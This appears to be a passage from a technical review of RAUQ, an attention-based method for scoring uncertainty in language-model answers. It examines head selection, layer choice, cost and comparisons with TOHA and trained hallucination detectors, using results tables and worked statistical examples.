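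Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that attention to the preceding token keeps a text locally coherent, and that a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what usually comes next. But a head's weights sum to 1, so when the preceding token gets less weight, other tokens get more, possibly including tokens in the prompt. Lookback Lens is based on the opposite expectation, that a model hallucinates when it attends too little to the prompt. Both explanations can be true in different heads, which would match the mixed correlations in Mistral, but then neither explains hallucination in general.

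*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) restates the head rule and calls the selected heads "uncertainty-aware", as RAUQ's inventors do. But the rule only compares the heads' average attention weights and doesn't test whether they respond to uncertainty.

A drop can even prevent the rule from choosing the informative head. Suppose the layer in the worked example has a second head with a weight of 0.55 throughout. When the first head stays at 0.6, the rule chooses it and the score is 0.50, as before. When the first head drops to 0.1, its average is only 0.35, so the rule chooses the second head instead. The score is then 0.55 rather than the 0.77 that the first head would give, and most of the difference between the two answers' scores disappears.

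The absolute attention weight seems to work at least as well overall as its drop below the head's usual level, which is hard to explain if only the drop matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried measuring the drop directly by subtracting the head's average over the last five tokens from each weight. For Llama-3.1 8B, this lowered mean PRR from 0.413 to 0.366. Much of that fall comes from the news summaries in CNN/DailyMail, where RAUQ's own PRR is 0.452 in some of the paper's comparisons and 0.157 in another, possibly because the figures come from different runs. Without this dataset, mean PRR fell from 0.410 to 0.390. Subtracting the average helped on TruthfulQA and the medical questions of MedQUAD.

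Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with Layer Integrated Gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They computed these estimates for the step that combines the heads' outputs and divided the result into equal segments to stand in for the heads. Mean PRR over seven datasets was 0.440, compared with 0.444 with attention weights and 0.377 for perplexity. They conclude that RAUQ could work for models without ordinary attention. The result also weakens the case that specific attention heads are essential, although the segments may still reflect what the heads do.

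Attention alone detects few errors. Applying the head rule to the Attention Score, with the prompt left out, gave a mean PRR of 0.144, compared with 0.101 for an average over all heads. Perplexity, which uses token probabilities but no attention, reached 0.370. RAUQ, which combines attention with token probabilities, reached 0.413.

Removing attention from RAUQ but keeping the recurrence lowered mean PRR to 0.330. This drop is weaker evidence for the attention signal than it looks, because removing the weight is the same as fixing it at 1, which also makes doubt about an early token last much longer. A fairer test would replace the weight with a constant such as the head's average. If that did nearly as well, RAUQ's gain would come mainly from letting the influence of earlier tokens fade at a suitable rate.

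### Results for base models

The main evaluation covered seven question-answering, three summarization and two translation datasets, with 817 to 2,000 test examples each. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored translations with COMET, an automatic translation metric, and used accuracy for multiple-choice and mathematical questions. For the rest they used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees with a reference answer or with the document it summarizes. The table gives RAUQ's mean PRR, with the best of 15 other scores in brackets.

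| Model | Questions | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.396 (0.347) | 0.429 (0.419) | 0.452 (0.415) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.358 (0.356) | 0.213 (0.253) | 0.438 (0.406) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.421 (0.416) | 0.392 (0.375) | 0.473 (0.422) |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.392 (0.358) | 0.181 (0.192) | 0.465 (0.439) |

RAUQ ranks first in 10 of the 12 combinations, though the strongest competing method varies. Its lead is clearest on translation. On question answering, the lead is substantial for Llama and Falcon but negligible for Qwen. RAUQ falls behind only on summarization, where perplexity does better for Qwen and the Attention Score does better for Falcon. Its summarization result for Llama is also less certain than it looks, because it includes the higher of the two figures for CNN/DailyMail.

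Perplexity is RAUQ with $\alpha = 1$, so comparing the two shows what the attention term adds. Averaged over the table's 12 combinations, the attention term raises PRR from 0.357 to 0.384, but AUROC only from 0.710 to 0.716. PRR here stops after half of the answers are rejected and takes degrees of quality into account, so the attention term may help mainly in finding the worst answers. It would help little in separating right answers from wrong ones over the whole range.

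RAUQ performs poorly on TruthfulQA, even though the examples that motivated it come from that dataset. For Qwen, its PRR was −0.020, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random, while a score based on agreement between sampled answers reached 0.340. Vazhentsev and colleagues also checked Llama's answers by hand. Of the 20 answers with the highest RAUQ uncertainty, 19 were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 with the lowest. Most of those 10 repeated common misconceptions, which may also have made Internal Confidence less reliable on this dataset.

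Across three more base models, with 360 million, 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, RAUQ had the highest mean PRR, at 0.401 against 0.385 for the next best method. It came first on translation for all three models but was well behind on summarization for the two small ones, and with the smallest it scored 0.356 against 0.457. On question answering with the 70B model, RAUQ is second according to the paper's text but ninth of 15 in the corresponding table, where its score of 0.360 is close to the leader's 0.385.

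### Cost

RAUQ adds very little computation. Generating and scoring an answer took 1.17 seconds on average with RAUQ and 1.16 seconds with a score that uses only the answer's probability. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, took 6.40 seconds.

But the software must make the attention weights available. LM-Polygraph doesn't collect them from models that run on vLLM, a popular program for fast text generation, so RAUQ's users may have to accept slower generation. LM-Polygraph's ordinary generation step outputs attention weights by default. If the timing experiment used this code, the baseline of 1.16 seconds may already include the time spent producing them.

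### How unsupervised RAUQ is

The head rule uses no labels, but the constant $\alpha$ depends on them indirectly. Vazhentsev and colleagues set it to 0.2 using Llama-3.1 8B and a small set of examples from outside the test datasets, and kept this value for all base models. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 gave Llama its best results on every dataset except the multiple-choice dataset MMLU. A user of a similar model can therefore probably keep 0.2 without collecting labels.

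Instruction-tuned models needed different settings. For these, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and a signal based on entropy replaces the token's probability:

$$s_i = \log|V| - H_i$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The comparison that supports this signal used the test datasets themselves. With Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, mean PRR was 0.400 with entropy and 0.367 with probabilities. RAUQ's reported result for this model thus comes from settings that test labels helped to choose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the other instruction-tuned model, is a cleaner test.

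Setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 gives attention a much smaller weight. If only $\alpha$ changes in the worked example, the scores become 0.27 with the drop and 0.25 without it, instead of 0.77 and 0.50.

With the entropy signal, attention has more influence than this suggests. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so $s_i$ is close to 12 when the model is certain. The attention term multiplies the previous token's confidence, which is then also large. A drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the new confidence about as much as a rise in entropy from 0 to 0.6, which is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. Attention can therefore affect the ranking, but large differences in entropy outweigh it.

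The gain over entropy alone is correspondingly small. Across the two instruction-tuned models and three tasks, RAUQ's mean PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the plain average of token entropies. The plain average did slightly better than RAUQ on GPT-OSS's translations. The Attention Score did best on both models' summaries, with PRRs of 0.321 and 0.230, compared with 0.196 and 0.150 for RAUQ. For instruction-tuned models, most of RAUQ's accuracy comes from the entropy of the predictions, so the choice of head can add only a little.

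The defaults in the released code mostly match the paper. For a model with 32 layers, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* uses layers 10 to 22, counting from zero. These are the eleventh to the twenty-third layers, which make up 13 of the 32, or 41 per cent of the total.

| Model type and signal | $\alpha$ in the code | $\alpha$ in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Base, probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
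| Base, entropy | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, entropy | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two mismatches involve combinations that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested but don't recommend. A more practical risk is that the code doesn't detect whether a model is instruction-tuned. Its instruction-tuning and entropy settings are both off by default, so unless the user changes them, RAUQ uses probabilities with $\alpha = 0.2$ on chat models, a combination meant for base models.

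### Comparison with trained detectors

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven supervised detectors on ten datasets, using Llama-3.1 8B. They trained each detector either on the dataset used to test it (in-domain) or on all the others (out-of-domain). The table gives mean PRR. The figure for perplexity is the average of its published results on the same ten datasets.

| Detector | Main input | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
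|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD+MSP | Hidden states and answer probability | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| Factoscope | Hidden states and token ranks | 0.194 | 0.026 |
| RAUQ | Attention and token probabilities | 0.432 | 0.432 |
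| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.385 | 0.385 |

When the training and test data come from the same dataset, five of the seven trained detectors do better than RAUQ, the best by 0.106. Sheeps and SATRMD+MSP, which use hidden states, are clearly ahead of RAUQ, although Vazhentsev and colleagues write that it falls short only of attention-based detectors. A trained detector is therefore the better choice when suitable labels are available.

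On unfamiliar datasets, RAUQ performs far better than all seven trained detectors. This is little evidence for its choice of heads, however, because perplexity also beats all seven without using attention. The result mainly shows how badly the trained detectors transfer between tasks as different as translation and mathematics.

Trained detectors can do much better when the new data are closer to the training data. Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead, a small transformer that uses every head's attention to a few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They trained it only on biographies, with labels from GPT-4o. On texts about seven other subjects, including cities, films and inventions, it beat the best unsupervised score by 10 to 23 percentage points of AUPRC. UHead also worked on Russian, Chinese and German biographies after training in English. All these texts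 describe well-known people, places or things, so the training and test data differ much less than in the RAUQ experiment. The study didn't compare UHead with RAUQ.

UHead learns in training which heads to use, and can also learn whether attention in a given head rises or falls at an error. RAUQ can't determine this for an individual answer, but it also can't overfit to the training data.

Results on speech models fit the same pattern. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* uses RAUQ's entropy version as one of its baselines. Logistic regression on attention features consistently outperformed the uncertainty-based baselines on VoxPopuli, which contains recordings of parliamentary speeches that match the training data. Uncertainty scores were more effective on CALLHOME, which contains telephone conversations.

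## How stable RAUQ's heads and layers are across inputs and tasks

RAUQ chooses its heads again for each answer, but if those heads generally attend to the preceding token whatever the input, it should choose the same ones nearly every time. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked how often this happens in Llama-3.1 8B on WMT14, a set of French sentences to translate into English, and CoQA, a set of conversational questions. For each of the 13 layers from 10 to 22, they report the three heads RAUQ chose most often and how often it chose them.

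### How often the same head wins

The table gives the most common head in each layer, its share of answers, and the combined share of the top three heads. The last column gives the probability that a random translation and a random CoQA answer get the same head. It shows a range when heads outside the top three could change the result noticeably.

| Layer | WMT14: commonest head | WMT14: top three | CoQA: commonest head | CoQA: top three | Same head across tasks |
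|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (87.5%) | 99.9% | 0 (95.2%) | 99.9% | 0.15 |
| 11 | 10 (99.2%) | 99.9% | 10 (76.8%) | 89.2% | 0.76 |
| 12 | 12 (100%) | 100% | 12 (100%) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 13 | 28 (100%) | 100% | 28 (100%) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 14 | 19 (84.2%) | 99.6% | 16 (27.0%) | 70.6% | 0.03–0.17 |
| 15 | 6 (99.9%) | 100% | 6 (95.0%) | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 30 (99.7%) | 100% | 30 (91.3%) | 100% | 0.91 |
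| 17 | 12 (83.0%) | 99.7% | 12 (76.7%) | 96.8% | 0.64 |
| 18 | 29 (46.2%) | 86.3% | 29 (54.6%) | 87.6% | 0.27–0.32 |
| 19 | 11 (97.2%) | 99.9% | 11 (61.5%) | 82.3% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 3 (99.7%) | 100% | 3 (66.0%) | 93.6% | 0.66 |
| 21 | 10 (50.9%) | 93.0% | 10 (74.7%) | 88.4% | 0.40–0.41 |
| 22 | 9 (99.3%) | 99.8% | 9 (64.2%) | 93.1% | 0.64 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues write that the most common head accounts for more than 90 per cent of inputs in most cases. This is true on WMT14, where it does so in 8 of 13 layers, but not on CoQA, where it does so in 5. They also write that the top three heads cover more than 90 per cent of inputs in the less consistent layers, but one layer on WMT14 and five on CoQA fall short. Most of these layers are within a few percentage points of 90. In layer 14 on CoQA, however, the top three heads cover only about 71 per cent, and the two leading heads are almost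 tied.

Adding up the agreement $A$ (the probability that two random inputs get the same head) over all 13 layers gives the number of layers in which two inputs share the chosen head on average. This is about 10.8 for translations and about 8.4 for CoQA answers, compared with 0.4 if the rule picked heads at random. The choice is therefore far from arbitrary on either dataset, but clearly less stable on CoQA.

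Part of the difference may come from answer length. The experiments allow up to 107 tokens for a translation but only 20 for a CoQA answer, and an average over fewer tokens is noisier. Suppose that one head's weight on the preceding token averages 0.6 in the long run and another's averages 0.5, and that both vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second head would have the higher average in about 27 per cent of 4-token answers, which have three such weights per head, but in only about 3 per cent of 31-token answers.

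Length can't explain everything, though. In layers 10, 18 and 21, the most common head has a larger share on CoQA than on WMT14. In layer 10, the two datasets also differ in which head is most common, whereas this kind of noise would only narrow that head's lead.

Some of the switching is also between heads that share their keys and values. In the usual implementation, each group is four consecutive heads, so heads 8 to 11 form one group. The three heads selected most often in layer 21 on CoQA, 10, 8 and 9, are all in that group. In layer 20 on CoQA, heads 3 and 0 are in the same group and together are selected for 90 per cent of the answers. When heads in one group attend to the same token, they pass on the same information, so a switch between them matters less than it appears to from the head numbers.

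### Agreement between translation and question answering

The commonest head is the same on both datasets in 11 of 13 layers, all except 10 and 14. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the heads as fully aligned in six layers, including layer 10. In that layer the top three are indeed heads 10, 0 and 18 on both datasets, but the order differs. Head 10 wins on most translations and head 0 on most CoQA answers. If $p_h$ and $q_h$ are a head's shares on the two datasets, the probability that a random input from each gets the same head is

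$$\sum_h p_h q_h = 0.875 \times 0.043 + 0.123 \times 0.952 + 0.001 \times 0.004 \approx 0.15$$

RAUQ picks the same layer 10 head for two inputs far more often when they come from the same dataset than when they come from different ones, with a within-dataset probability of 0.78 on WMT14 and 0.91 on CoQA. This is one of the clearest cases in the data of the choice of head depending on the task, but comparing unordered top-three lists does not show it at all.

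Layer 14 is harder to interpret. RAUQ most often selects head 19 on WMT14 and head 16 on CoQA. These heads are in the same group, but the selections on CoQA are widely scattered.

A random translation and a random CoQA answer share about 8 heads over all 13 layers, almost as many as two CoQA answers do. Changing the task therefore adds little to the disagreement already present among CoQA answers. Agreement between the two datasets is lower than the average agreement within them, and layers 10 and 14 account for roughly two thirds of that difference.

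This evidence comes from one base model and two datasets. Results could differ for summarization, mathematical reasoning, instruction-tuned models and other model families. The published shares also combine right and wrong answers. If attention drops at errors, the head that usually ranks first should do so less often in wrong answers, and separate shares for the two groups would test this. A head that ranks first equally often in both groups would still be usable, since its attention weights could differ between them even if its rank doesn't.

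### Does a fixed head do as well?

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a version of RAUQ that uses one fixed head per layer for all inputs, chosen using 100 validation examples for each task. Its mean PRR over 12 datasets was 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the normal version, which chooses heads separately for each answer. The fixed heads did better on six datasets and worse on the other six. The largest differences were a gain of 0.015 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and a loss of 0.014 on MedQUAD's medical questions.

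This control matters because RAUQ uses the same attention weights to choose a head and to compute the score, which can cause two problems. First, choosing the highest of several noisy averages inflates the result. If two heads have a long-run average of 0.5 and vary as in the earlier example, the higher of their averages will be about 0.57 in a 4-token answer and 0.52 in a 31-token answer. Short answers would then look slightly more certain just because they are short. Second, when attention drops in the informative head, RAUQ can choose a different head instead.

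A head chosen beforehand on other answers avoids both problems. If these problems did serious damage, the fixed heads should have scored higher. The nearly equal means suggest that the damage is small, or that some benefit of adapting to each answer offsets it.

The test isn't very demanding, however, because the two versions often use the same heads. If the fixed head is the most common one in each layer, fixing it changes the head in only about 1.5 of the 13 layers for an average translation and 3.2 for an average CoQA answer. PRR rose by correspondingly little, 0.001 on WMT14 and 0.009 on CoQA.

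When RAUQ selects different heads for different inputs, those heads tend to have similar average weights, since otherwise it would select the same one every time. This similarity limits the loss from mixing scores on different scales. The loss was large in the earlier invented example only because one head's scores were always far higher.

Vazhentsev and colleagues call the fixed heads optimal but don't explain the criterion. If they used labels to find the heads with the best PRR, the result suggests that the label-free rule does nearly as well as choosing heads with labels. But 100 examples give a noisy estimate of PRR, so better heads may exist. If they used average attention instead, the experiment shows only that choosing new heads for each answer is unnecessary, and the fixed heads could still be poor ones. Either way, the experiment doesn't test whether heads chosen for one task work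 on another. Using the WMT14 heads on CoQA would test this, and layers 10 and 14 would be the most important to check.

Differences this small are meaningful only within one experiment, because RAUQ's mean PRR varies between the paper's tables. For Llama-3.1 8B on the same 12 datasets, it is 0.413 in the main evaluation, 0.395 in the fixed-head test and 0.388 in the comparison of probability with entropy. The drop from 0.413 to 0.395 comes from the CNN/DailyMail news summaries, where RAUQ's score falls from 0.452 to 0.189. Scores on other datasets also change between these two tables. For example, the MedQUAD score rises from 0.241 to 0.317, which is five times the largest difference between fixed and changing heads. Some means also cover fewer datasets, such as the 0.380 in the layer comparison below, which covers six. Comparing the fixed heads' 0.394 with the main result of 0.413, instead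 of the 0.395 from the same test, would make them look much worse than they are.

### Adding head selection to the Attention Score

The tie between fixed and changing heads does not show whether the highest-attention head is a good choice. Vazhentsev and colleagues provide some evidence by adding parts of RAUQ, one at a time, to the Attention Score, which normally uses all heads and includes the prompt. The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1 8B.

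| Dataset | Original score | Answer tokens only | Answer tokens, selected head |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.154 |
| SamSum | 0.083 | 0.117 | −0.043 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.351 |
| WMT14 | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| WMT19 | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| MedQUAD | −0.295 | −0.305 | −0.113 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.081 | −0.020 | −0.025 |
| CoQA | −0.028 | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| SciQ | −0.142 | 0.124 | 0.161 |
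| TriviaQA | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| MMLU | 0.209 | 0.232 | 0.414 |
| GSM8K | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| Mean | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.144 |

Most of the gain from selecting a head comes from two datasets. PRR rises by 0.192 on MedQUAD and 0.182 on MMLU, but by an average of 0.014 on the other ten. On MedQUAD the improved score is still negative, so rejecting answers at random would work better. PRR falls on three datasets, with the largest drop on the dialogue summaries in SamSum.

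The large gain on MMLU may come from taking a maximum across heads instead of an average, rather than from one particular head that reliably detects errors. MMLU answers have at most 3 tokens, so the rule chooses a head from only one or two weights. The selected head's score is therefore close to the highest weight that any head puts on the preceding token.

A head that RAUQ chooses frequently isn't necessarily better than the average of all heads. RAUQ's rule chooses heads more consistently on the translation dataset WMT14 than on CoQA. Yet compared with averaging all heads, head selection lowers PRR by 0.009 on WMT14 and raises it by 0.028 on CoQA. Two datasets are too few to establish a general relationship between consistency and usefulness.

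The results for summaries are especially uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, reports the same figures as the later version for the nine other datasets but different ones for the three summarization datasets. In the first version, selecting a head lowered PRR on XSum from 0.595 to 0.547 and barely changed it on SamSum, from 0.269 to 0.271. In the later version, selecting a head raises PRR on XSum and lowers it considerably on SamSum. The Attention Score has no adjustable constant that could explain the reversal, so the summaries or the way of judging them must have changed. Conclusions about which heads work for summaries should wait for a result that holds despite such changes.

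### Random and averaged heads in the full formula

Neither experiment shows how much head selection contributes to RAUQ itself, because the Attention Score uses neither token probabilities nor RAUQ's recurrence. The obvious control is to keep the full formula and replace the selected head with a random head or the average of all heads, but Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report this test. They compared averaged and selected heads on TruthfulQA but measured only attention, and a larger difference in attention may not improve the ranking once the score includes token probabilities.

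In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez of the French institute CEA-List use averaged attention heads in RAUQ's recurrence. They argue that the choice of a single head rests only on observation and may discard useful signals from the others. Averaging removes this choice, so the selected head can't vary across inputs or tasks. Another variant uses attention rollout, which multiplies the averaged attention maps of successive layers to estimate how attention accumulates through the model.

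They vary the attended tokens as well as the heads, using attention to the preceding token, to all earlier tokens or only to the input. Their main finding, from experiments on six instruction-tuned models, is that attention to the input is better suited to detecting intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict or go beyond the supplied text. For these errors, attention to the preceding token may be the wrong signal, even if RAUQ consistently finds a head that attends to it.

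Averaging heads also changes the size of the attention term, which makes a direct comparison hard to interpret. Suppose that every token has a probability of 1 and that $\alpha$ is 0.2. With a constant attention weight $a$, the confidence of later tokens approaches

$$c = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8a}$$

At a weight of 0.6, typical of a head that attends strongly to the preceding token, the confidence is about 0.38, and the attention term supplies 48 per cent of it. At a weight of 0.05, which might result from averaging over heads when most attend weakly to that token, the confidence is 0.21 and the attention term supplies only 4 per cent. The score then depends almost entirely on token probabilities, as perplexity does, and the same would often happen with a random head.

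If averaged heads did worse, the cause could be their low weights and not a loss of information. To correct for this, one could rescale the averaged weights so that their mean matches that of the selected head, or adjust $\alpha$ for each version on separate data. Without such a correction, RAUQ's rule could perform better only because it picks heads with weights large enough to influence the formula. That may be useful, but it doesn't mean the heads are especially sensitive to uncertainty.

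### One layer, the middle third or all layers

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared several choices of layers on six datasets. The table shows PRR for Llama-3.1 8B. When a choice included more than one layer, they used the highest uncertainty among those layers.

| Layers | WMT14 | WMT19 | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 only | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.267 | 0.514 | 0.385 |
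| 25 only | 0.359 | 0.519 | 0.244 | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.462 | 0.371 |
| 30 only | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.168 | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.456 | 0.320 |
| 14 to 18 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.240 | 0.365 | 0.258 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| 10 to 22 | 0.394 | 0.509 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.265 | 0.506 | 0.380 |
| All 32 | 0.386 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.260 | 0.490 | 0.377 |

Layer 22 has the highest mean, but identifying it requires labels. The middle third of the layers requires none and scores only 0.005 lower, and using every layer lowers the score by another 0.003. Part of layer 22's lead may also be luck, if it was picked as the best layer on these same datasets. A user without labels therefore loses little by keeping the default range, and the exact boundaries of that range hardly matter.

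Picking a single layer without labels is riskier. Layer 30 has a mean of 0.320, 0.060 below the middle third, and most of the gap comes from the two translation datasets and MedQUAD. Yet several of the examples of a striking drop in attention at a wrong word come from layer 30, including the one about fortune cookies. A clear pattern in a few attention maps is evidently a poor guide to how well a layer ranks answers overall.

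The best single layer also depends on the dataset. Of the three in the table, layer 22 is best for translation and for the science questions in SciQ, layer 25 for MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, and layer 30, narrowly, for CoQA. Choosing the best of the three for each dataset would give a mean of about 0.391, which is 0.012 above the middle third. The selection gap on these test data is at least this large, because one of the other 29 layers could be better.

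Layers with unstable heads don't seem to perform worse. In layer 22, RAUQ picks the same head for two random CoQA answers only about 48 per cent of the time, yet this layer alone has a PRR of 0.267 on CoQA, slightly higher than the middle third of layers. Layers 14 to 18 include the two layers whose head choices vary most on CoQA, but their PRR on that dataset is only 0.007 below that of the full range.

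When RAUQ uses several layers, its score is the maximum across them, so a head's stability matters only in the layers that often supply that maximum. These tend to be the layers whose chosen head attends least to the preceding token. Such layers probably have no dominant head, and several heads may attend to that token about equally. The choice of head could therefore be least stable in the layers that determine the score. Data on how often each layer supplies the maximum would settle this, but Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report it.

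How the layers are combined makes little difference. Over all 12 datasets, average PRR is 0.413 with the maximum, 0.412 with the median and 0.404 with the mean. In the first version of Vazhentsev and colleagues' paper, the median was slightly ahead of the maximum, at 0.403 against 0.401, and only the summarization results differ between the two versions. The maximum's lead over the mean comes almost entirely from MedQUAD, where PRR is 0.249 with the maximum and 0.154 with the mean. On the other 11 datasets, the average difference between them is less than 0.002.

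## Choosing heads from a hundred labelled answers: TOHA

TOHA (TOpology-based HAllucination detector) chooses heads by checking, on about 100 labelled answers, whether they behave differently when the answer is wrong. RAUQ skips this check and picks the heads that attend most to the preceding token. Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free, but a user still has to obtain the labelled answers. The selection also has to be repeated for an unrelated model, because head 5 in one model doesn't correspond to head 5 in another.

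TOHA is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, an earlier version of the study). An answer counts as grounded if the documents support it and as hallucinated if they don't.

### How far the answer lies from the prompt

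TOHA treats a head's attention map as a graph. Every token is a point, and the link between two tokens has length $1 - a$, where $a$ is the weight that the later token puts on the earlier one. Strong attention therefore means a short link. The software regards the prompt's tokens as already connected to one another. It then goes through the remaining links from shortest to longest and keeps a link only if it joins two parts of the graph that were still separate. It stops when every answer token has a path to the prompt. The total length of the links it has kept is the topological divergence,

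$$D_h = \sum_{(i,j) \in F_h} \left(1 - a_{ij}^{(h)}\right)$$

where $F_h$ is the set of those links in head $h$. There is exactly one link per answer token, so dividing by the number of answer tokens gives the average link length.

Suppose the prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the answer has two, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The table gives invented weights for an answer strongly connected to the prompt and for one weakly connected to it. Each answer token puts its remaining weight on itself.

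| Link | Weight (strong) | Length (strong) | Weight (weak) | Length (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ to $p_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $g_1$ to $p_2$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $g_2$ to $p_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $g_2$ to $p_2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $g_2$ to $g_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In both answers, the shortest link joins $g_2$ to $g_1$ and has length 0.4. In the strongly connected answer, the next link attaches the pair to $p_1$ and has length 0.5, so the divergence is 0.9, or 0.45 per token. In the other answer, the shortest link from the pair to the prompt has length 0.9, so the divergence is 1.3, or 0.65 per token.

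The token $g_2$ barely attends to the prompt in either case, but it counts as connected through $g_1$, which is reasonable because information from the prompt can reach it that way. But in a long answer, the links between answer tokens can dominate the score. If 20 answer tokens form a chain with a weight of 0.6 at every step and only one link leads to the prompt, the averages become 0.405 and 0.425, so the difference between the two answers shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02.

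The divergence also doesn't depend on which prompt token an answer attaches to. Many heads put a large weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and a link to that token shortens the total as much as a link to the sentence that contains the answer.

### Ranking the heads

TOHA chooses its heads in four steps.

1. For each labelled answer, the software computes the divergence in every head.
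2. It ranks the heads by the difference between the average divergence of hallucinated and grounded answers,

$$\Delta_h = \bar D_h^{\text{hallucinated}} - \bar D_h^{\text{grounded}}$$

3. Starting with the top head, it adds one head at a time, up to ten. After each addition it averages the divergences of the heads chosen so far and computes the AUROC of that average on the labelled answers.
4. It keeps the number of heads with the highest AUROC.

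A new answer's uncertainty score is its average divergence in the selected heads. Because the heads are ranked, the procedure compares only ten sets of heads, each containing the one before it.

Ranking by a plain difference ignores how much a head's divergence varies among answers of the same kind. A head with a difference of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30 ranks above one with a difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the values follow normal distributions, the first head has an AUROC of 0.59 and the second has 0.76. Dividing each head's difference by its standard deviation would correct the order.

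The difference is also signed, so a head whose divergence is lower for hallucinated answers ranks at the bottom of the list, even if it separates the two groups well.

### What luck alone would find

With so many heads and so few answers, some uninformative heads will look useful by chance. With $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ grounded answers, the difference between the two group averages for an uninformative head has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, in units of the head's own standard deviation. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows what this implies for the best of 1,024 independent, uninformative heads.

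| Hallucinated answers | Grounded answers | Expected largest difference | AUROC on the labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

With 100 answers split evenly between hallucinated and correct, chance alone would produce a head whose mean scores for the two groups differ by about 0.65 standard deviations, giving an AUROC near 0.68. If only 10 of the 100 answers are hallucinated, the selection is less reliable than with 50 balanced answers, so a user whose model rarely hallucinates needs more than 100 labels.

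Averaging several lucky heads makes the problem worse. The top ten of 1,024 uninformative heads would have an average difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. If they are independent, averaging them leaves this difference unchanged but cuts the spread within each group to about a third. The combined score then reaches an AUROC of about 0.88 on the labelled answers and 0.5 on any others. TOHA uses the same answers to rank the heads and to decide how many to keep, so a high AUROC at that stage is not evidence that the heads are good. Reusing the answers can also lead to keeping too many heads. Setting some answers aside for choosing the number of heads would help, but it would make the ranking noisier. None of this inflates results on separate test answers, where a lucky head only lowers the score.

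The danger is smaller than this calculation suggests because real heads are correlated. If 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the expected best difference would fall to 0.50 and the AUROC to 0.64. Averaging correlated heads would also reduce the spread much less than averaging independent ones, so the combined score would stay well below 0.88. A mistaken choice matters less too, because the second-best of several near-duplicates performs almost as well as the best.

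A hundred labelled answers should be enough to find a few very good heads, but not to rank the many that are only slightly useful. With 50 answers of each kind, a head with a true difference of one standard deviation (an AUROC of 0.76) would outscore every uninformative head about 95 per cent of the time. A head with half that difference would do so only about a quarter of the time.

### Heads that recur across datasets

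Bazarova and colleagues found that the same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, stood out on three datasets. Comparing datasets is the right kind of check, because a head that ranks high by luck on one has no advantage on another. If ten of 1,024 heads were chosen at random for each dataset, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.001, so luck is not a plausible explanation for four.

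Correlation between the heads weakens the argument a little. If the four heads were near-duplicates, they would rank together, and their recurrence would count as one coincidence instead of four. That one coincidence would still be very unlikely, so the finding is good evidence that some heads differ reliably between grounded and hallucinated answers.

The recurrence of the same heads across the three datasets is weaker evidence about why they recur. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer in all three datasets, and a head's divergence rises with length, the head would recur without responding to hallucination itself. Comparing answers of similar length would separate the two explanations.

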